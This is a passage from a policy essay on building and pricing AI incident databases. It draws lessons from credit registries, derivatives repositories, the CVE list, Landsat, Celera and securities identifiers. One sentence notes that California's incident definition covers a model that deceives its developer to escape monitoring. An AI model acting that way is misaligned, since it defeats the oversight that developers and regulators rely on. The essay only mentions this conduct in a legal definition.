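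Public credit registries only partly substitute for private credit bureaus, though. Jappelli and Pagano (2005), in *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing*, explain that a registry covers every loan above a set size but usually gives only each borrower's total debt. A bureau misses lenders that don't join, but it has details of individual loans and adds court records and credit scores, so a lender learns more from using both than from using either alone. PERC (2021), a research group, also treats registries as complements to bureaus. The registry's minimum loan size largely determines how the two divide the market. A low minimum can put private bureaus out of business, while a high one leaves them to cover loans to households and small firms. An AI law could similarly require serious incidents to be reported to a public registry and leave private firms to collect data on routine failures.

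Separate national registries can also fail to give a complete record of a company that operates in several countries. In 1992 the Italian industrial group Ferruzzi controlled nearly 300 companies, only about 100 of them registered in Italy, and borrowed heavily at home and abroad. It owed almost $20 billion when it ran into trouble in 1993, and Jappelli and Pagano think its debts could grow so large partly because nobody had a complete view of them. An AI developer may sell the same model in a hundred countries, so a set of national incident registries would have the same weakness.

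AI developers would have less reason than lenders to share data voluntarily. Lenders both supply and use credit data, so a bank has a reason to join a bureau even if no law requires it. AI developers would supply most incident reports, while much of the benefit would go to insurers and hospitals, so compulsion matters more for AI. Djankov and colleagues also suggest that public credit registries succeeded in poorer countries partly because politicians can't easily use them to favour some borrowers over others. Politicians would be much more tempted to use an AI registry this way, since it would cover a dozen powerful companies, one of which has been fighting the White House.

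### Derivatives trade repositories

Before 2008, banks privately arranged most derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company defaults. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, some traders feared that firms that had sold insurance against its default owed up to $400 billion. DTCC, a company owned by the financial industry, ran a single register that covered most of this kind of insurance. It listed $72 billion of insurance on Lehman, and after offsetting contracts cancelled out, the sellers had to pay only $5.2 billion. Separate registers would have made that sum very hard to calculate, because a firm's debts on one register might cancel out what others owed it on another.

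In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that firms should report all privately arranged derivatives to trade repositories, which are central databases of contracts. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and an EU regulation of 2012 allowed several repositories to compete. When EU reporting began in February 2014, firms could choose among six.

Regulators soon found that they couldn't combine the records. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a member of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said that its staff couldn't find the "London Whale" in their data. The nickname referred to a JPMorgan trader whose positions had lost the bank about $6 billion the year before. The American rules specified which facts to report but not a common format, so firms described the same kind of contract in different ways, and they would have done so even if they had all reported to a single repository.

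Competition between repositories also made it harder for regulators to total the contracts reported. EU law required both sides of a contract to report it, and each could choose its own repository. Suppose two banks sign a contract for $100 million, and one reports it in London and the other in Warsaw. A regulator that adds the two totals counts $200 million. If it deletes one of any two reports with the same date and amount, it may delete a separate contract. To match the reports reliably, it needs a contract number that appears in both, but banks often failed to agree on one. American law also required foreign regulators to promise to cover certain legal costs before they could see the data, until Congress repealed that requirement in 2015.

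Regulators kept the competing repositories and standardised the identifiers. Every firm that trades derivatives now needs a legal entity identifier. Both sides of a contract report it under the same transaction identifier, and a product identifier shows the type of contract. International guidance on transaction and product identifiers came out in 2017. The United States began requiring product identifiers in January 2024, and the EU adopted the international versions of both that April, almost 15 years after the G20 agreement. With these identifiers, a regulator can match the two reports of a contract and find all of a firm's contracts across repositories. The identifiers don't correct a wrong amount or reveal a contract that neither side reported.

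Even an identifier doesn't need a single issuer. In derivatives reporting, dozens of organisations compete to issue the codes for firms, under one foundation's rules, while a single body issues the product codes. AI would need similar codes for developers, model versions and incidents. If Duolingo's language tutor, which runs on an OpenAI model, gave a child dangerous advice, both companies might report it, and without a shared number a regulator might count two incidents. A shared number also helps regulators catch mistakes in derivatives reports, because both sides of a trade keep records and their reports can be compared. It can't do this for many AI incidents, because only the developer has a detailed log.

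### The CVE list

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that has given software flaws standard numbers since 1999. Before that, two security products could use different names for the same flaw, and customers couldn't easily tell. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for the list, and MITRE, a nonprofit contractor, runs it. Hundreds of software companies and research groups assign the numbers under common rules, and anyone can analyse the flaws. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology fell behind in 2024 on the severity scores it adds to the list, CISA and private firms could attach their own analysis to the same numbers.

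The CVE program's weak point was its funding. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the program was about to expire without a renewal. CISA used an option to extend the $57.8 million contract for 11 months, until 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reports that the extension came at the last minute, when people were already setting up rival organisations.

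Several members of CVE's board launched the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to keep the programme stable and independent (Tenable, *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year*, 2025). A computer-security centre in Luxembourg started a decentralised numbering system, and the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database. Both European projects still recognise CVE numbers, which was sensible because dropping them would have brought back the confusion of the 1990s. But this means neither fully replaces CVE.

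In January 2026 the CVE board heard that there would be no funding cliff at the second deadline in March, but it hadn't seen the terms of the new arrangement, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. In June, DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. A statute would make it harder for officials to drop the programme by letting a contract lapse, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

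CVE is also struggling with volume. By mid-September 2026, the list had grown by more than 67,000 entries that year, according to O'Flaherty's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). IT Brew's *The industry’s beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026) quotes a manager at the code-hosting site GitHub, who said that vulnerability reports there had risen 224 percent in three months and that the quality of CVE entries had fallen. AI helps people write code and find its flaws faster. Lisa Olson of Microsoft, who sits on the CVE board, complained that it takes "forever" to get anything done.

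CISA published a plan that month to improve data quality. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts said the plan didn't address how to identify the affected software. CISA also hadn't released its baseline figures, which outsiders need to tell whether quality is improving. The plan has no deadlines either, O'Flaherty notes, and critics still call the programme a single point of failure.

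Competition would probably have pushed a slow list of software flaws to improve, but two lists that numbered the same flaws differently would have been less useful than one. A better remedy is to keep one set of numbers, have several governments and companies pay for it, and give at least one other organisation a full copy and the legal right to continue it. An AI incident list could start that way, but it would be harder to run. Engineers can usually reproduce a software flaw and confirm that two reports describe the same one, whereas an AI model may behave differently the next time, or its developer may have replaced it, so editors would need to judge whether two reports match.

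### Three public databases of AI incidents

AI already has several incident collectors, but they have no shared numbers. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the incident monitor of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the definitions below, except the OECD's definition of a hazard. That definition and the 2026 counts are from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The AIAAIC count is from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

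| Database | What it counts | Where the records come from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms that involve an AI system | Public submissions, mostly news articles, checked by human editors | 1,460 incidents in 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents that led to listed harms, and hazards that plausibly could | Groups of news articles, sorted by language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026 |
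| AIAAIC | Sudden public events that cause or could cause harm, and controversies | Public sources and submissions, reviewed before publication | 905 entries in May 2024 |

The OECD monitor has about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but it doesn't necessarily cover ten times as much harm. Its software groups related articles only if they appear within four days of each other, so it may record two incidents when newspapers cover one in July and return to it in September, after the company publishes its investigation. It also includes general articles about trends. The AI Incident Database can undercount, because a single entry can stand for thousands of cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025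 cases.

AIAAIC's definition covers only events that become public, so it excludes a near miss that a developer keeps to itself, however serious. In practice the other two would miss it too, because all three rely mainly on news and other public sources. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes this reliance for the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. As a result, coverage is good for dramatic events in English but poor for slow or hidden harm, such as a credit model penalising some neighbourhoods.

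A researcher could match some entries by hand, using company names or linked articles. Merging whole databases is much harder. Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that the repositories have no common schema, whereas software security has CVE numbers. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common schema. For now, anyone who adds the three totals will count many incidents two or three times.

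Having several teams analyze one set of records already works well. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. That registry, a newer project, adds required fields on how an AI agent failed, which the general databases leave optional or don't explicitly include.

New laws are adding collectors of incident reports faster than anyone is connecting them. Under the EU's AI Act, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and those on the most powerful general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports. American states have done slightly better on definitions, because New York adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident". A developer can therefore use one test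 for both states, though it still reports to each. The EU's definition requires actual harm, while California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An event could therefore be reportable in California but not in the EU.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based database against compulsory reports. California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the news-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never recorded more than four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a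 perfect correlation). When the researchers used each source to judge whether the problem was rare, growing or under control, the two judgments agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance.

The gap is partly due to definitions, since the state counts minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. A second or third database built from the same news would have done little to close it. California's mileage data helped more, because it could be used to calculate incident rates. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though the decline wasn't statistically significant.

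### What must be single and what can be plural

The case for a single shared system is strongest for identifiers. The derivatives repositories could keep competing once the codes were standard, and software-security firms can disagree about a flaw's severity while using the same CVE number. The most urgent identifier for AI is probably a code for each model version, since developers change their models so often. Developers could assign these codes themselves under common rules, much as software companies assign CVE numbers.

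Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting legal definitions eventually have to be reconciled, because they determine what a company must report. Systems for classifying incidents don't need to agree in the same way. One may sort incidents by technical cause and another by the harm they did, and a database can use both.

The case for sending all first reports to a single office is weaker. One office could receive each compulsory report, number it and immediately send copies to every authority entitled to see it, which would spare a developer from reporting the same incident separately in Illinois, California and New York. But that office could lose or suppress a report, so the copies should go out automatically. Injured people and hospitals would need another way to report. How much any of them would disclose depends heavily on confidentiality.

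More than one organization should continue to test AI systems. Britain's testers have already found vulnerabilities that might have been missed if the only tester were American. More than one team should also analyze the records, because a second team costs little once it has them.

A government could measure whether AI needs more than one incident collector by running a one-year trial in healthcare. Developers would report to one organisation and hospitals to another, using the same definition of an incident, and a third team would then match the records. Epidemiologists use the overlap between two such lists to estimate how many cases both missed. If the lists contain *a* and *b* incidents and share *m*, the estimated total is *ab/m*. Suppose developers report 400 incidents, hospitals report 300, and 120 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 1,000. The two lists together contain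 580 of these, including 180 that only hospitals reported. If 285 incidents had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 421, and the hospitals' list would have added 15.

The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Dramatic incidents would probably appear on both, which would make the estimate too low. The problem would be severe for news-based databases, since they draw on the same newspapers. Even a large gap would show only that a second source of reports is worth having, and one organisation could manage both sources. To find out whether a second organisation is worth paying for, an outside team should recheck a random sample of the first one's records, including the reports it dismissed, and count how many serious incidents it misclassified.

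## What the data should cost

A database of AI failures might cost millions of dollars a year to collect, but an extra copy costs almost nothing. Charging for access keeps out people the collector could have served at almost no extra cost, but giving the data away leaves the collector with no income from users.

A data seller can charge whatever price earns it the most profit, or just enough to cover its costs (cost-recovery pricing). It can also charge only what it costs to supply one more user (marginal-cost pricing). For data that is almost nothing, so a tax or levy pays for collection. A seller can also charge different users different prices.

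### One database under four rules

Suppose that collecting a year's incident reports and evaluation results costs $16 million, and that 1,000 organisations have some use for them. The organisation that values them most would pay almost $100,000 a year, the next would pay $100 less, and so on down to nothing. If P is the price and Q is the number of users, then P = $100,000 − $100 × Q.

A profit-maximising seller charges $50,000, the price at which P × Q is largest, and sells to 500 users. It takes in $25 million and keeps $9 million after costs. Each user gains the difference between the most they would have paid and the price. That gain ranges from nearly $50,000 to nothing and averages $25,000, so the 500 users gain $12.5 million in total. Adding the seller's profit brings society's net gain to $21.5 million. The other 500 organisations go without the data, although supplying them would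 have cost nothing extra.

| Rule | Price | Users | Seller's profit | Users' gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | $50,000 | 500 | $9 million | $12.5 million | $21.5 million |
| Cost recovery | $20,000 | 800 | Nothing | $32 million | $32 million |
| Free | Nothing | 1,000 | −$16 million | $50 million | $34 million, less the cost of raising the money |
| Different prices | $80,000 for the 200 keenest, free for the rest | 1,000 | Nothing | $34 million | $34 million |

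If two collectors each gathered all the records, they would spend $32 million between them. Sales at any single price would bring in at most $25 million, so at least one collector would lose money. In this example the market can't support full competition, though a public funder could pay a second team to recheck a sample.

Charging different prices reaches everyone without a tax, so it looks best in the table, but the seller has to know which 200 organisations value the data most, and all of them have a reason to hide how much they value it. Sellers usually go by something visible, such as size. Artificial Analysis's free feed for organisations with fewer than 150 employees, for example, favours a small hedge fund over a large charity hospital. The seller also has to stop free users from passing the data on, so a researcher who found a dangerous pattern in the reports couldn't publish the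 records behind it.

Under cost recovery, the seller largely decides what counts as a cost. It can raise its costs by spending more on marketing, or by putting a higher value on its database and claiming a return on it. Newbery, Bently and Pollock (2008), in *Models of Public Sector Information Provision via Trading Funds*, warn that this leeway can make cost recovery look rather like profit maximisation in practice. Customers of financial data companies have disputed fees for similar reasons.

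### When free supply is worth the tax money

Free supply yields $2 million a year more than cost recovery, before counting the harm from raising the $16 million through taxes. Taxes do harm because people work, hire or buy a little less to avoid them. Free supply is therefore better only if that harm is less than $2 million (12.5 percent of the money raised), or if people who would never buy the data also benefit.

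Newbery and colleagues reviewed estimates of this waste and chose a range of 15 to 35 percent, with a central figure of 25 percent. At 25 percent, free supply yields $30 million, $2 million less than cost recovery. Even at 15 percent, it yields slightly less. If only buyers mattered, an agency funded by general taxation should charge the $20,000.

A levy on the industry might waste much less. If companies spend $300 billion a year on computing power, a levy like the one Thomas proposed for an industry regulator could raise $16 million at a rate of about 0.005 percent. The damage from a levy grows roughly with the square of its rate, so one this small should hardly change what anyone buys. A new levy for this purpose alone would still cost money to administer.

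The second condition is likely to hold for safety data, because most people at risk from a faulty model will never buy a database. If a hospital learns from an incident report that a model misreads drug doses, the hospital's patients benefit. If a researcher finds the same fault in reports from three hospitals, the developer can fix it for every other hospital that uses the model. Some beneficiaries may not use AI, such as the customers of a water utility that blocks an attack because its staff read about an earlier one.

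Only the 200 organisations that the $20,000 price keeps out matter for this comparison, since the other 800 have the data either way. With taxes wasting 25 percent, those 200 would have to bring other people $2 million of benefit a year, an average of $10,000 each. One small hospital could provide all of it by sparing its patients $2 million of harm that the hospital would not have had to pay for.

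Buyers' bids can also understate what the data are worth. A company that builds a product from the data can't charge its customers for everything they gain, so it bids too little. In a simple model from Newbery and colleagues, the true value is one and a half times the bid.

### Landsat

The US government has tried nearly all of these rules on images from Landsat, a series of satellites that have photographed the Earth's land since 1972. An image cost $200 in 1979, according to NASA's *Open Data*. A 1984 law moved the programme into private hands, in the hope that sales would pay for its future. NASA puts the peak price at $6,000 an image, while the US Geological Survey, which distributes the images, puts it at $4,400. Demand fell sharply, and in 1992 Congress concluded that the cost had hindered scientific use. In 1999 the government set a price of $600 for images from its newest satellite,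 to cover the cost of producing and delivering them. It made new images free in 2008 and the whole archive free by early 2009.

*Opening the archive* (2012) reports that USGS distributed about 25,000 satellite images in 2001, the most in any year when it charged for them, and about 2.5 million in 2010, when they were free. Removing the charge can't explain all of that hundredfold rise, because computers and internet connections also improved. Download counts also exaggerate the benefit, since someone who once chose a single image carefully may now download hundreds and barely look at most of them. But some of the increase was clearly valuable. USGS describes graduate students who based their research on one image because they couldn't afford more, and one image can't show change over time, such as a forest's recovery from a fire.

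At the $600 price, 25,000 images would have raised $15 million, but most of that money would have come from the government itself. USGS found that the buyers were mostly federal agencies, and universities and contractors spending federal money. Each agency also had to handle the paperwork. Safety data would have the same problem if its main customers were regulators and public hospitals.

A later survey suggests that a single price suited users badly. Half of the established American users would have paid no more than $182 an image, according to NASA, and half of the new and returning users no more than $49. Yet 5.5 percent of users would have paid $5,000 or more. A price of $600 excluded most of the first two groups and collected only a small part of what the third would have paid.

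An earlier price cut gives better evidence of cause and effect. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price from $4,400 to $2,500 and let scientists share images with each other for free. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, matched about 24,000 scientific papers to the places they studied. They compared places that already had many clear images in 1985 with places that had few, because a lower price should matter more where there was more to buy. After 1995 the number of papers about the first group roughly tripled relative to the second. Growth was fastest among scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries, and newcomers studied twice as many new places as established users did.

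Nagaraj and colleagues can't separate the effects of the price cut and the right to share, because both took effect at the same time. They suspect that sharing may have mattered more. If so, a cheap AI database with a strict ban on redistribution would lose much of the benefit.

In *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (2015), Abhishek Nagaraj also studied how the images affected business. Nagaraj divided the Earth's land into 9,493 blocks and located 740 major gold discoveries made between 1950 and 1990. The satellites' tape recorders failed and clouds hid the ground, so some blocks got usable images years later than others for reasons unrelated to gold. Nagaraj compared the change in discoveries after a block was mapped with the change over the same years in blocks not yet mapped. According to the published version, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, mapping nearly doubled the rate of significant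 discoveries, and new entrants' share of them rose from about 10 percent to 25 percent.

Large mining companies could already pay for surveys from aircraft, which probably explains why small ones gained most from the public images. An AI database might help a small insurer more than one that can afford its own testers. But the gold study ends in 1990, long before the images became free, so it shows the value of having public images at all, not the effect of cutting their price from $600 to zero. It also can't show how many of the deposits someone would have found later anyway.

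### Celera's genes

Around 2000, a private company, Celera, and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing human DNA. The public project released its results freely. Celera charged for access to its data and required companies to negotiate with it over any products they developed using the data. Its restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene too, which happened within two years.

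*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compares genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that were in the public domain from the start. Celera's genes led to 20 to 30 percent less subsequent research and product development, and the gap persisted after Celera's restrictions ended. The comparison would be misleading if Celera's genes had been less promising to begin with, but Williams got similar results from several methods.

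The finding matters for AI because selling data first and releasing it later is a common compromise. A private collector might sell incident reports for two years and then release them, and by then developers would have replaced most of the models involved. But Williams measured what happened to genes after someone had sequenced them, not whether competition from Celera sped up the public project. A ban on charging could also prevent the collection of data that only a paid collector would gather.

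### The British trading funds

A trading fund is a part of the British government that has to cover most of its costs from what it earns. In 2007 the Treasury and the business department asked Newbery and colleagues what would happen if the six trading funds that sold the most data stopped charging for it. The researchers concentrated on bulk digital data, which cost almost nothing to copy, and estimated the effects in millions of pounds a year.

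| Trading fund | Data it would give away | Benefits | Net cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordnance Survey | Detailed maps and transport networks | 168 | 12 |
| Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency | Bulk vehicle data | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Companies House | Bulk company records | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Land Registry | Property prices and boundaries | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Met Office | Wholesale weather data | 1.2 | 0.3 |
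| Hydrographic Office | Copyright licences | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The net cost to the government is lower than the subsidy each fund would need, because companies that benefit from free data pay more tax. Ordnance Survey, the mapping agency, would need a subsidy of about £30 million a year. The Hydrographic Office's digital charts and publications failed the test, so Newbery and colleagues recommended that the office keep charging for them.

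Their test uses the elasticity of demand, ε, and a multiplier, λ. With a straight demand line and free copying, ε is the proportion by which use would grow if the price fell to zero. λ is the ratio of the total benefit of the extra use to what the new users themselves would pay. If raising public money wastes 25 percent, free supply beats cost recovery when λ × ε is more than about 0.5. In the AI example, use grows from 800 organisations to 1,000, so ε is 0.25 and λ has to be at least 2, which corresponds to the same $2 million of outside benefit as before.

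Newbery and colleagues had some evidence on ε. For example, after the Australian Bureau of Statistics stopped charging in late 2005, downloads rose from just under 1 million in 2004–05 to 4.5 million in 2006–07. For λ they had mostly anecdotes, and they chose broad ranges such as 2 to 4. They also checked whether the answers held with no multiplier. For Ordnance Survey, free supply was still the better option on the most cautious assumptions they found plausible. Their conclusion that it should give away its basic maps is therefore much more reliable than the £168 million figure.

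### Does free data starve its collector?

A collector that sells nothing depends on whoever subsidises it. In 2025 the White House budget office proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent. Congress refused, and *NASA is funded. Now what?* (Kiraly and Koeppel, 2026) lists Landsat among the threatened programmes that the final law specifically protected. But according to OKDiario's *Trump may be about to hit NASA where it hurts most*, NASA's next budget request would pay for "one final government satellite" and then move gradually to a commercial service.

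Charging didn't protect Landsat either, because high prices drove away the customers who were supposed to fund it. The British Land Registry shows that who controls the income can matter more than the price. In the late 1980s its fees covered its costs, but the money went to the central government, and managers had to ask the Treasury for a budget each year. The managers told Newbery and colleagues that these budgets were too small and that a large backlog built up. In 1993 the registry became a trading fund with more control over its money. It still charged enough to cover its costs, and the problem did not return.

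Congress could give an AI collector similar protection by setting a levy in law for several years and having it paid directly to the collector. Some British registers are already funded in nearly this way. Companies have to register and pay a fee that covers most of the database's cost, so the register can afford to give the data away. The vehicle agency would have lost only 0.16 percent of its revenue by making its bulk data free.

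Secure funding also risks leaving the collector with little reason to improve. Newbery and colleagues suggest tying part of the subsidy to how much people use the data. For AI data, the funder would have to count the organisations using it rather than downloads, because one program could fetch the same file a million times. Cost recovery doesn't remove the risk, since a monopoly that can pass on its costs has little reason to control them.

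Giving the data away also removes the evidence of their value that sales provide. If 800 organisations pay $20,000 each, the data are clearly worth $16 million to them. Without sales, a collector could spend $60 million on records worth $50 million and nobody would notice. USGS estimates value from user surveys and commercial prices instead, and its *Landsat’s Economic Value increases to $25.6 Billion in 2023* puts each image at $390. The $25.6 billion total rose mainly because people accessed more images, and the thousandth image in a bulk download is surely worth less than the first. The operator of an AI database would do better to ask users which decisions the records had changed.

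### Prices for each kind of AI data

Newbery and colleagues recommend free supply mainly for "unrefined" data, which nobody else can provide. They would keep commercial prices for most "refined" products, which another company could make from the unrefined data. This is a sensible way to divide AI data too.

Basic safety results for widely used models should be free, because they would benefit many more people than the organisations willing to pay for them. A hospital that wants a model tested on its own patients' notes should pay for that test, because it costs money to run and mostly benefits the hospital. The same reasoning applies to Arena's private evaluations, although developers paying their own evaluators creates a conflict of interest. Dangerous findings shouldn't be for sale. If a researcher needs security clearance to read them, the collector could reasonably charge for the background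 check, because each check costs money.

Incident reports have the strongest case for being free, once private details are removed. Developers and hospitals write most of them, so the collector mainly pays for checking and editing, and each additional reader may spot a pattern that others missed. Insurers and consultants could still sell forecasts built on the reports. The British model should be changed so that developers pay the same yearly fee however many incidents they report. Companies can't easily avoid registering, but developers can often hide a failure, and a fee for each report would encourage them to do so.

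Compute-use records that identify a cloud provider's customers are commercial secrets, so the collector shouldn't sell them. Totals by industry and region are much less sensitive, and insurers need them to calculate failure rates. Cloud providers already keep most of the underlying figures for billing, so these totals should be cheap to compile and free to use. Private providers can keep selling estimates of chip shipments and daily rental prices. SemiAnalysis and its competitors produce these estimates without any legal power to demand records, and investors who use them to make money can afford to pay.

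## Limits on a monopoly data provider

A sole supplier that starts with a fair price can raise it later, because users who depend on its data can't switch to another provider. It can also favour some customers, restrict how buyers use the data or let the quality slip. Financial firms have dealt with suppliers like this for decades, and regulators and courts have tried several ways to restrain the suppliers.

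### Share prices

A popular American share trades on many exchanges. To let investors see the best price on any exchange, the Securities and Exchange Commission makes each one send its latest trades and best offers to a central processor, which combines them into a feed of "core" data. Brokers have to buy this data and show it to customers who want to trade. The exchanges jointly run the feeds, propose the fees to the SEC and share the revenue. An AI register would be in a similar position if the law required developers to send it data and insurers to consult it.

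Each exchange also sells its own data. Someone selling 3,000 shares may see from the core feed that a buyer will take 1,000 at $10. The exchange's "depth-of-book" data might show that others will take 1,000 at $9.99 and 1,000 at $9.98, so the whole sale should raise $29,970. In 2006 the exchange NYSE Arca, which had been giving this data away, asked to charge brokers $750 a month for access, plus up to $30 a month for each professional user and $10 for anyone else.

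Such fees must be "fair and reasonable" and not unreasonably discriminatory. The SEC approved them without asking what the data cost to produce, because it thought competition would hold the price down. It argued that traders could use other sources and that an exchange that overcharged for data would lose their orders. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and banks, and a group of internet companies challenged the approval in court.

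Judge Henderson, writing for the court in *NetCoalition v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010), accepted the SEC's approach in principle but overturned its approval for lack of evidence. The SEC had described the data as unimportant to most traders but important enough that a high price would drive traders away. It noted that only 19,000 of the 420,000 professionals who bought Nasdaq's core data also bought its depth data. The court answered that few buyers doesn't mean a lack of market power, since those few may badly need the product. The SEC had no figures on how many would stop buying if the price rose, and the court gave little weight to the exchanges' own assurances. The court didn't require fees to follow costs, but it held that costs still matter because a price far above cost can indicate monopoly power.

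A supervisor could ask the same questions of an AI data seller that claims to have competitors. For example, an insurer that needs a developer's confidential incident reports can't use Arena's rankings instead, even though both cover the same model.

The buyers gained little from winning the case. Two weeks before the ruling, Congress had changed the law so that an exchange's new fee takes effect as soon as the exchange files it. The same court then held that it couldn't review the SEC's failure to suspend a fee at that stage, according to Justia's *NetCoalition v. SEC* (2013). SIFMA (2025) accuses exchanges of filing incomplete proposals, withdrawing them just before the SEC's deadline for suspending them, and refiling nearly the same thing so that the fee stays in force. In 2018 the SEC found that NYSE and Nasdaq hadn't justified some of their fees, but the court threw out that decision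 in 2020 because the challengers had used the wrong procedure. The case was by then 14 years old, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends 14-Year Case Over Data Fees Back To SEC*. An AI data law should keep a new fee from taking effect until the supervisor approves it, and give users a clear right of appeal.

### The new plan for core data

Brokers have to buy core data, so the SEC decided in 1999 that the fees for it should bear some relation to cost. In practice, the SEC approved fees that market participants had agreed on. In 2024 it approved a single plan to replace the three that govern core data. The new plan gives the largest exchange groups less voting power and has an independent administrator. The existing plans told customers that the administrator would start contacting them on 1 September about moving their accounts (CTA and UTP 2026). The new plan must take over by May 2027.

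The SEC (2026) approved the plan's first fee schedule on 26 June without a cost analysis. The exchanges' committee had argued that such an analysis would be arbitrary because each exchange would divide its shared costs between trading and data in its own way. The committee instead raised some fees by 15.95 percent, to match about ten years of inflation in data processing, and cut others. It expected total revenue to stay within 1 to 2 percent of the current level. SIFMA (2026) objected that nobody could show the fees were lawful without information on costs. The SEC replied that cost isn't the only acceptable test and that insisting on it could delay the reform.

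SIFMA represents the buyers, but its argument is stronger. If the old fees were too high, new fees that raise the same revenue are too high. The SEC did require the plan to publish its user numbers and revenue every quarter, and to file an analysis and a revised fee schedule after two years. Those figures should show whether higher fees drive users away, but they won't show what it costs to provide the data. An AI data body could avoid most of this dispute by having no other business, because its accounts would then show that cost directly.

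The exchanges also compete with the public feed they run. Their own feeds are faster and more detailed, so they gain when serious traders find the public feed inadequate. The SEC calls this an inherent conflict of interest. In 2020 it adopted a rule to let rival firms buy the exchanges' raw data and build their own combined feeds. Nearly five years later, SIFMA was still asking the SEC to set a deadline for pricing that data or find another way to introduce competition.

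A monopoly data provider can also favour itself over its customers. In the early 1980s a self-regulatory body wanted to charge data vendors such as Instinet for market information while competing with them by selling enhanced data to its own subscribers. According to Henderson's opinion, the SEC rejected the fee in 1984 and limited the body to recovering its expenses. If an AI data body's customers sell analysis, it would be simpler to bar the body from selling analysis itself.

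### Securities identifiers

A CUSIP number is a nine-character code for an American or Canadian security. The American Bankers Association owns the system, and the data company FactSet (2026) describes its subsidiary CUSIP Global Services as the exclusive issuer. FactSet bought that business from Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 2022 for about $1.9 billion. A US security's international number (ISIN) is its CUSIP number with "US" in front and a check digit at the end. Banks need the codes to settle trades and report to regulators, so they can hardly avoid using them.

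Many European banks got their US ISINs from information services that already paid S&P, but S&P also charged the banks for using the numbers in their own databases. In November 2009 the European Commission took the preliminary view that S&P was abusing a dominant position by charging unfairly high fees, according to McGuireWoods' *EU/UK Competition Law Newsletter* (2011). The Commission compared the fees with a benchmark from the International Organization for Standardization, described in *Standard & Poor's past prijs identificatienummers financiële producten aan*, on a Dutch parliamentary news site. By that benchmark, S&P shouldn't have charged these indirect users at all, since supplying them cost it nothing. Its prices to direct users also appeared to exceed the cost of distribution.

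S&P disputed the allegations but settled in November 2011. It agreed to stop charging banks in the European Economic Area for using the numbers. It also agreed to sell a basic daily file of US ISINs, separately from its other data, for $15,000 a year, according to Mondo Visione's *Antitrust* (2011). Buyers who need only the numbers therefore no longer have to pay for a bundle. The European fund industry estimated that the settlement would save about $100 million a year in fees, according to A-Team Insight's *Efama Applauds EU Commission Decision to Protect European ISIN Data Users*.

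The settlement didn't cover the United States. A New York broker and two investment managers sued there in 2022, and a federal judge let their monopolisation claim proceed the following year. They asked to represent firms that had paid CUSIP licence fees between March 2018 and March 2025 (WatersTechnology, *Plaintiffs propose to represent all non-database Cusip licensees in last 7 years*). The judge certified the class on 28 August 2026, and the case now goes to trial or settlement talks (Natale, 2026, *Federal court moves to certify class in Cusip antitrust suit*). Certification lets the three firms sue on behalf of the rest of the class, but it doesn't decide whether the fees were unlawful.

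A second dispute is about access to the codes. In February 2026 a Pennsylvania organisation that wants to raise money for infrastructure accused CUSIP Global Services and FactSet of shutting it out of US capital markets, according to WatersTechnology's *Pennsylvania entity files antitrust suit against Cusip Global Services*. In an August court filing, plaintiffs argued that a monopolist has no "unfettered right to choose its customers", according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US antitrust claims against S&P Global, FactSet* (2026).

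If the law required a code for every version of an AI model, whoever owned the codes could charge every hospital that stored one, or keep a developer off the market by refusing to issue one. Congress could prevent both problems by putting the codes in the public domain from the start and letting a rejected developer appeal.

### TRACE and the Legal Entity Identifier

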